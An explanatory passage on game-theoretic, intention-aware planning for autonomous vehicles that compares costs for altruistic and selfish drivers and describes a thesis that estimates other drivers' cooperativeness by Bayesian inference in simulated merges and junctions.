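An altruistic agent incurs a higher cost when the other agent is selfish. If agent 1 has an angle of 45° and agent 2 is selfish, they swerve by 0.5 and 0.25. Agent 1's cost is 0.31 and agent 2's is 0.125, compared with 0.222 each if both were selfish. A car that is more considerate than the drivers around it will keep incurring this higher cost, and it gains no protection against a driver who makes a dangerous mistake.

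Consideration for the other car also does not determine who goes first. If both cars at the go-or-yield crossing have an angle of 45°, each tries to minimise the total cost. The total is 1 if A goes first and 4 if B goes first, but B going first is still an equilibrium because neither car can lower the total by changing its action alone.

The engineer chooses the ego car's angle and has to estimate everyone else's. The master's thesis *Game-Theoretic Intention-Aware Planning For Autonomous Vehicles* (Seferlis, 2023) does this by Bayesian inference. The planner keeps a probability for each range of angles and updates it from the last 4 to 10 observations of how the others move. In simulated motorway merges and junctions without traffic lights, its average prediction error fell almost to zero, and it predicted better than planners with fixed angles.

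Each simulated driver had an angle and moved according to the same model that the planner used to estimate that angle. The initial guesses were never more than 40° off and were usually within 20°. Real drivers are harder to estimate because, as shown earlier, a selfish person who minds closeness more can move exactly like a cooperative one. A planner that mistakes such a person for a cooperative driver may predict her swerve correctly but still be wrong about whether she will let it merge.
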